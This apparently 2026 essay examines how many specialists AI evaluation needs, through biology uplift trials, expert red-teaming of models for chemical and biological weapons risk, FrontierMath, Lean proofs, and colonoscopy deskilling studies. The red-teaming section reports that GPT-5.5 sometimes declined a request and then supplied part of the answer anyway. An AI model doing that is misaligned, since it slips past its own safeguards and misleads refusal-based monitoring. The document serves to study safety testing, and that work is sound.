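The best model of early 2025 already outscored 94% of the virologists, even in their own areas. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as they did on the text-only questions. Newer models have gone much further:

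| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists without AI | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with AI models of mid-2025 | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |

Anthropic reports the best result from several versions of a model, while SecureBio averages at least ten runs of one version, so small differences between their figures mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later GPT-5.5, outscored every virologist who had taken the test.

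The test is more informative when a model fails than when it passes, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, while one that can answer them may not be much help either.

### From written answers to the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help carries over to practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five exercises that stood in for steps in making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

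Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three exercises. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, as it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group generally got further through the steps of each exercise. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence and estimated that AI made success on a typical exercise 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

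The benefit was small partly because novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In one exercise, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Tests like the VCT can hide this problem, because experts write the questions in technical terms that a novice might not know to use.

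Experts also misjudged what novices could do. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

The trial needed little expert grading, because instruments counted the cells and measured the other products. But the participants spent about 22,600 hours on it, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the work ended, which is longer than a developer about to release a model can wait.

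### How ABC-Bench recruited its experts

Testing a model on a computer is quicker. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks that combine biology with programming: designing DNA fragments, solving a problem about the security screening of DNA orders, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. A program scores the results and gives partial credit.

For the human baseline, the team wanted people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. Each also needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming in Python, and the team checked their CVs. Participants had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, about a third of what TasteVal paid its machine-learning researchers.

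The experts were not allowed to use AI. The team enforced this with the screenshots that the freelance platform Upwork takes while people work, and by comparing the submissions with answers written by models. The experts spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks.

| Task | Experts | Experts' average | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 33% | 70–100% |
| Screening of DNA orders | 13 | 22% | 39–78% |
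| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 20% | 51–100% |

Liu and colleagues tested eight models and left out any attempts that a model refused. Four models refused all or nearly all of the screening task, so the score range for that task covers only the other four. On each task, every model that had a score beat the median expert.

That was a low bar on the fragment task. The experts' average and the share of experts each model beat imply that about seven of the 12 experts scored close to zero, four scored about 75% and one got full marks. Three of the eight models scored below all five experts who succeeded. The models were therefore more reliable than the group as a whole, but not much better than its capable members.

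The task's format may explain many of the low scores. Biologists normally design fragments by hand or with dedicated software, but the task required a Python program, and several experts made coding errors. Liu and colleagues suggest a better baseline would let people use their usual tools. They also think early feedback would have led some experts to spend more time checking their work.

### What STREAM asks about experts

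*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard, is meant to let readers spot such problems. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers following the standard disclose how many experts were in a baseline, how they found them, the experts' fields, their education or experience, and anything likely to skew the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group.

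The standard also calls for details on how long participants had, how long they actually spent, what resources they could use and how the developer motivated them. These details must be in the developer's own report, even if someone else collected the baseline and published them elsewhere. If experts grade open-ended answers, the report should also include how many graders there were, what qualifications they had, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed.

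The number of experts matters because one person can greatly change a small group's average. On ABC-Bench's robot task, if one of the nine experts had scored 100% instead of zero, the average would have risen by 11 percentage points. A 95% interval for that average runs from about zero to 41%. Testing more experts would narrow the interval but would not correct for poor motivation or an unfamiliar format, which lower the human score and can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

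Larger baselines sometimes already exist. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given 57 people a biological sequence-design task since 2018, and Anthropic used their results as a baseline for Mythos Preview. Some of those results probably date from before AI could have helped the participants. On average, the model beat at least three quarters of them but not the best one.

STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is. It was written for benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials. Its criteria aren't meant to be sufficient for red-teaming, which developers now rely on heavily.

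### Probing a model before release

More than a dozen outside experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Two specialised in defence against chemical weapons. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide.

Anthropic had set two thresholds. A median rating of 2 or more would suggest that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher threshold, for helping skilled teams develop new weapons, required a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three experts in total. The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

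The ratings influenced which safeguards applied. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher level, citing weaknesses in scientific reasoning and strategic judgement like those the experts had described. It applied the safeguards for the lower level, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can be exempt from the filters.

A dozen experts can be enough for a rule like this. If 22% of all suitable specialists would have given the model a 4, a random panel of 12 would include none of them only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A panel with no 4s is therefore good evidence that the true share is below a third. With three experts, the same reasoning rules out only shares above 63%. But the calculation assumes a random panel whose members judge independently, while developers choose people they can find and trust.

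Anthropic also ran two paper-based uplift trials with biologists who had doctorates or similar training but no background in weapons or biodefence. Twelve people used the model to write a laboratory protocol, and ten used it on a broader planning exercise. Each person had up to 16 hours, so the trials could have taken as much as 352 hours of the participants' time, not including grading.

The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors that would have made the procedure fail, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. In the planning exercise, outside experts found technical gaps even in the plans they rated highest. These gaps counted as evidence that the model could not yet replace an expert, and people without specialist training would probably have missed them.

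SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much smaller. During one week of access in April 2026, three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. In one conversation, a model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, a match that only someone who knew of the study could have noticed.

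GPT-5.5 refused so many questions in two of the experts' fields that they could not measure its knowledge of those fields. Anthropic had avoided this problem by giving its testers a version of its own model trained without refusals. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's ability to help experienced people plan sophisticated work was still a critical concern, but it was up to OpenAI whether to release the model.

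These judgements are becoming harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its conclusion about biological risk from Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it released the next model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the public form, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards in biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use the other form, because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

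*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, agrees that the September model probably fell short of the higher threshold. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It calls for more experts and for independent checks of Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

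### Why the pool is small

These checks could weaken even without a general shortage of biologists, because each question may require someone from a narrow specialty. Virologists usually need long training before they may handle dangerous pathogens, and they learn some skills only by handling them. Developers must also trust the people they recruit, because those people may see a model without its safeguards and learn where it is most dangerous.

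The group of people who design the tests is also small. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-authored the VCT, ABC-Bench, STREAM and the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues. A mistaken assumption shared by this group could affect several tests at once. But *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, so an organisation with money can still recruit.

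Secrecy makes it harder to train newcomers because it leaves them with few complete examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues withheld the instructions for their screening task, and STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. Both precautions are reasonable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that several developers share details with government safety institutes and argues that a wider group of reviewers could help improve the methods.

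Experts also know things that are hard to put in writing, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn such skills better by watching. But many novices succeeded at growing cells, so not every practical skill requires years with a mentor.

Laboratory robots may make some manual skills less important. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three trials. A person still set up the experiment and passed photographs and error messages to the model. If robots do more of this work, specialists may get less of the practice that helps them recognise when a written procedure would fail.

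### How much probing can run automatically

Once specialists have decided what counts as dangerous, a computer can put their questions to every new model. SecureBio does this with BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-selected prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, using separate filters as well as the model's own training. Such a test can show within hours whether a new version is less safe on those prompts than the last one.

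Automated tests can also extend the experts' findings to later versions of a model. Anthropic's experts probed an earlier version of Mythos Preview because their work took too long to leave until the final version was ready. Automated tests then suggested that the released version had similar abilities, so Anthropic did not have to repeat the probing.

Models may also replace some of the participants in written trials. When Mythos Preview worked on the protocol task alone, it made an average of 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored novices who had AI help. A developer could therefore estimate the risk on such tasks without recruiting as many people. This is good evidence that fewer experts could do this testing, though specialists still wrote the scoring rules, and neither result shows how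 people would perform in a laboratory.

Automation has worked less well for judging new ideas. Anthropic dropped an automated test of creative biology because probing by experts had superseded it, and another test because of doubts about its tasks and scoring. Neither had much influence on earlier decisions. Mythos Preview's most important weaknesses were overconfidence, needless complexity and a failure to challenge bad assumptions. An automated grader could check for these, but experts would first have to show that it detects them in unfamiliar plans.

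Even counting refusals can be difficult. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer. A program that checked only for refusals would record such a reply as safe. A more capable automated grader might detect the partial answer, but it would need a reliable way to tell useful information from harmless generalities.

The review of Mythos 5.1 recommends new automated tests as well as more experts, because expert probing may become too slow as models improve. It says the tests should target the steps that still prevent people from causing catastrophic harm. Specialists would have to identify those steps and revise the list as models become able to help with them.

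## Mathematicians as question writers and proof checkers

A mathematical proof is valid or invalid no matter who wrote it, and a computer can now check it if it is written in a suitable language. Mathematicians can therefore be certain about a proof, while biologists can seldom be certain from reading a laboratory plan that it would work. This makes mathematics the best case for the view that checking AI takes few experts. But someone still has to make sure that the computer is checking the right thing, and so far that has usually been a mathematician.

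### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a researcher in the right branch of mathematics typically needs several hours to solve one, or days for the hardest. Ken Ono, one of the question writers, told YesPress that he struggled to invent questions ChatGPT would get wrong (*The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*).

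Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. Like the private questions of Humanity's Last Exam, those 50 can help show whether a model has learned the others.

The model submits a short computer program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and the scoring software compares this with the stored answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Scoring takes little work because no mathematician has to read the model's reasoning. However, every question must have an answer that a program can compare, so the benchmark cannot include questions that require a proof. A model that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument still gets the point.

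The stored answers were much less reliable than the scoring. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now go through them. In June, it released a version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. That is a larger share than reviewers have estimated for Humanity's Last Exam. The research-level problems were no worse than the others, with faults in 19 of 50.

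If every fault had made the stored answer wrong, a model that solved all 350 problems would have scored only 58% on the original version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking similar. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the research-level set.

By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of the year. The corrections probably explain part of that gap, since a model could hardly have scored 94% with so many faulty questions. The benchmark is now nearly saturated.

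### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI next used problems with no known solution. These problems have no answer key that could leak or contain errors, but it is hard to grade a solution that no expert has seen before.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) describes Open Problems, a collection that had 50 entries by the end of July. Each entry is a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, containing only +1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one, but a program can check a candidate in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

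Each problem needs its own checking program, which mathematicians help write. Epoch AI says paying these mathematicians is its main cost. The programs can be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs might have failed to recognise a correct solution. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped choose the problems, warns in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that some programs may test for something weaker than the question asks. He considers human review essential. When a program accepts a solution, Epoch AI adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

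A checker also cannot tell whether a human or an AI solved a problem. In August, researchers settled a question about a mathematical structure called the Mathieu group M23 with AI help, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first recorded the result as a human solution. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

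Most open problems do not fit this format, because solving them requires a proof that something is always true. A program could check a counterexample to such a claim, but no single example can prove it.

### How a proof assistant checks an argument

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs as code. In Lean, a widely used one, a small core program called the kernel checks each finished proof. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few standard axioms or something it has already accepted.

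To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the writer first defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which a rule of arithmetic turns into 2(*a* + *b*), twice a whole number. If the writer left out the definition or used a rule that nobody had proved, Lean would reject the proof. A persuasive explanation cannot change the result, so this check avoids the main weakness of human and automated graders.

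OpenAI used Lean for its November 2026 result on matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many expected the true value to be 2. An OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible methods.

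The first half of the proof is a method that achieves 9/4, which OpenAI published in October. Several mathematicians have since reached the same bound with their own methods. The second half, in the November paper, proves that no method can do better. That paper is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, so checking it could take specialists months.

With Lean, a reader can be confident in the result without following those pages. According to Maier, the file that states the theorem is short and readable. It defines what counts as a method, counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such methods can approach. Another program, Comparator, checks that a proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness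 circuit bridge* (2026) reports that by December 5 an outside group had rebuilt the formal proof and run it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. The second checker protects against a bug in the first.

In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error. None of the papers had a Lean proof, and the withdrawal shows the value of having one.

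### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The Lean statement of the matrix result differs slightly from the paper's theorem, which also covers methods that use division. Maier points out that this matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers, methods can avoid division and keep the same exponent. But someone had to read the Lean statement to notice the difference, and know Strassen's result to judge whether it mattered.

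A small invented example shows how much worse the mismatch can be. Suppose a mathematician wants to test a model with an old question, whether two cubes can add up to another cube. A colleague writes it in Lean like this:

∃ x y z : ℕ, x³ + y³ = z³

In words, there are natural numbers *x*, *y* and *z* for which the equation holds. The model proves this with *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and *z* = 1. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because its natural numbers start at zero and 0 + 1 = 1. But the mathematician meant positive numbers, and it has been known for centuries that no positive numbers satisfy the equation. Adding the conditions *x* > 0 and *y* > 0 would make the statement match the intended question.

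Lean cannot find this mistake, because the proof is valid for the statement as written. Comparator cannot either, because it compares the model's theorem with the official one, which contains the mistake. To notice it, a person has to know what the question meant and read Lean well enough to see that the statement allows zero. Here the one-line proof would make most people suspicious. People would have no such clue in a proof millions of lines long, so it is safest to read the statement before any model attempts it.

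Something similar happened with a real problem, one of hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open when he died in 1996. It concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which usually means the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. But this share may never settle as you count higher. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 56% of the numbers up to 199 and 11% of those up to 999, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these levels. Mathematicians therefore distinguish an upper density, a lower density and an exact density, which exists only if the other two agree. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. Lean could accept both proofs without contradiction. The lower-density version is still open, and only a mathematician can say which version answers Erdős's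 question.

### How much work is left for mathematicians

Reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark on this principle. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and difficult. Volunteers and Google staff had already written 50 of them in Lean for an open library. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. A model then has to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

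Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the rest solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five. The formal statements served as stored expert input, so no expert had to grade any of the hundreds of attempts. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test in which models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. It needed live input from 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system.

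Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, that the 18 new statements may contain errors, and that Epoch is looking for specialists to review them again. This supports the view that few experts are needed, but that those few must have an unusual combination of skills.

Formal proofs also take a model extra work. After an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page paper, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model may therefore solve a problem but reach its spending limit before it can write the solution in Lean, so the 3% score could be too low. The method also works only for questions that someone can state with the definitions in Lean's library, and nobody has such definitions for good medical advice or a sound legal memo.

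Lean also doesn't show whether a correct proof contains a new idea, or why it works. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the Lean proof is about 17 million lines long and that the computer confirmed it before people could understand it.

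People can miss important results in such proofs. One step in the matrix paper gives a new lower limit on the size of circuits that test whether all items in a list are different, a question open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). Mathematicians have also begun to explain AI proofs in papers such as *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). Testers need mathematicians to spot important results and explain proofs if they want to know whether models can do original research, but not if they only want to know whether a proof is correct.

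### Answers that come from running code

Many tests outside pure mathematics use a weaker kind of machine check, in which a program computes the correct answer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to replace leaked exam questions. An AI model turns an existing problem into a template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. For example, a question about how many apples Alice has left after giving away 2 of her 5 can become one in which she gives away 19 of 83, and the program returns 64. Converting 1,319 school-level problems cost about $100, and testers can then generate as many new versions of each problem as they want.

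The new versions showed that models had relied on familiar questions. When only the details of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition changed, average accuracy across 16 models fell from 84% to 70%.

Six auditors with doctorates in science or technical subjects solved a sample of the questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 220 questions that kept the original calculation. But when the AI model had changed the calculation to make a problem harder, they accepted 1,733 of 2,299 questions at first, or 75%. Repairs and a second audit raised this to 95%. On the hardest source, a set of olympiad problems, the auditors accepted 155 of 244 questions in the first audit, or 64%.

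Cheng and colleagues found that some of the faulty questions had two possible readings, but the code computed only one answer. Suppose Alice gives away 2 of her 5 apples and then buys twice as many. She ends up with 7 if "twice as many" refers to the apples she gave away, or 9 if it refers to the 3 she has left. A program written for the first reading will return 7 every time without an error, and only a person who reads the question afresh is likely to notice the second. Other programs mishandled special cases, or drew values that made a supposedly hard problem trivial.

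The unchanged calculations did better partly because the team used a program only if it reproduced the known answer to the original problem. A human question writer had supplied that answer years earlier, so the machine check still relied on expert work. The harder problems had no such answer, so experts had to check them afresh.

Tests of database queries can also pass a wrong answer by luck. A model receives a question in English and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The tester runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query. If all the fractures in a hospital's sample data are from 2025, a search for fracture patients that ignores the year will return the same patients as one that asks for 2025. Some testers therefore run the model's query and the reference query on several databases and require the results to match on all of them.

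Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had two SQL experts judge the answers of two models without knowing how a strict and a lenient method had scored them. The experts found errors in only about 37% of the answers the strict method rejected, and in 15% to 18% of those it accepted. When the experts agreed with each other, each method matched their judgment only 74% to 80% of the time.

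Faulty reference queries caused some of the wrong rejections. An AI reviewer had flagged questions whose reference query looked defective. Experts confirmed a defect in 54.8% of these, against 20.0% of a comparison group, so the flags were useful mainly for deciding where to look first. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the benchmark's 508 questions have a defective reference query. Running the code more often or on more data cannot reveal that a reference query answers a different question from the one written in English.

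### A survey of early-career mathematicians

If machine checks need a small number of very good mathematicians, it matters whether young people still want to become mathematicians. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. Most were in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

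That is a striking share for such a short period, and the survey probably understates the current mood, because nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on October 6. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came even later.

However, the figure is a poor guide to how many will leave, because it counts the people whose chances of staying fell but doesn't measure how far those chances fell. If each person in the 70% became 10 percentage points less likely to stay, and the other 30% saw no change, about 7 fewer of every 100 early-career mathematicians would stay in academic mathematics. If the fall were 50 points each, 35 fewer would stay.

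The respondents were also not a random sample. Three graduate students at MIT organised the survey and spread it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous data.

The question also doesn't mention AI, so its wording would cover someone who had grown pessimistic about grants. This is plausible because *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found a similar change of mood among 916 young biomedical scientists after the United States disrupted research funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The mathematicians' answers concern a period full of AI results, and the rest of the survey was about AI, so AI is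 the more likely cause. But the survey's focus on AI may itself have encouraged gloomy answers.

Universities could lose mathematicians without an equal fall in the number of people who can check AI. Someone who leaves academia may go on to check AI systems for a company, and one respondent was considering a move into AI safety. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because the field would need more of them to keep up with AI. Universities could also lose many applicants and still fill their permanent posts. Cutting the number of posts would do more damage, and several respondents feared this would happen. One of them compared $2,000 of AI use with $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, and did not trust administrators to choose well.

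Those who stay may not want to spend their time checking. One respondent felt insulted when several professors sent them AI-generated proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Others were glad to have more time for teaching and explanation.

The survey also includes a few first-hand accounts of how using AI affects skill. One respondent sometimes asks AI to explain a paper step by step, and finds that doing so makes it harder each time to work through the next paper alone. Another avoids AI during their doctorate for this reason, but worries that students who use it will have more publications when they apply for jobs. These are personal impressions, and the survey did not test anyone's ability.

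## Measured skill loss among endoscopists and programmers

The mathematicians had only an impression that AI was weakening their skills. Two studies measured what people could do without AI after using it, one in experienced doctors and the other in programmers who were learning something new.

### Colonoscopies in Poland before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

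In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. A random schedule then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study covered September 8, 2021 to March 9, 2022, and compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

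The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for differences in the patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

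The detection rate fell more among the five women, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two thirds of the overall decline, and the men's drop could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

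### Objections to the Polish study

The study was observational, so something other than AI, such as differences between the earlier and later patients, may have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues say the later group included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, but the researchers adjusted for age.

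The change in workload is harder to rule out. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no record of inspection times. They list the extra work as a possible source of error.

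The results with AI switched on suggest that something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, a gain of that size would have taken the rate to about 36%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. Perhaps this system helped little, or the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful even when it was on.

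Some critics doubt that the doctors lost skill, because other measures did not fall significantly, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is more reassuring, but the doctors found only about 90 in total, so the study could have missed a sizeable change.

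Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. But three months also seems too short for people with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was running. If the problem is attention, it may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

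In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

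### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

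| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Three of the experienced doctors got worse between the first and last phases, and three got better. The group's result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. They appear to have kept more in the unadjusted figures, but mostly because of who did the final examinations. Three of the seven together did only 56 of the 476.

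Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results differ because a habit of relying on AI might fade once doctors stop using it. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

That explanation does not fit the results from a hospital in Yokohama, where doctors worked both with and without AI from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, and found no decline in detection without AI. But the doctors may have improved over those three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. The team's *Reply to Henry and East*, from February 2026, maintains that there was no sign of deskilling but adds that the studies differ too much in design to settle the question.

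The Polish result is still a reasonable warning, but it is weak evidence for the general claim that AI makes doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Why colonoscopy skill matters for testing AI

Testers of AI systems that detect growths need recordings in which someone, usually a doctor, has marked each growth. These marks are part of the gold labels, but a pathologist also examines the removed tissue under a microscope and decides whether it is an adenoma. A doctor who has become worse at telling one kind of growth from another would therefore do limited damage to the labels.

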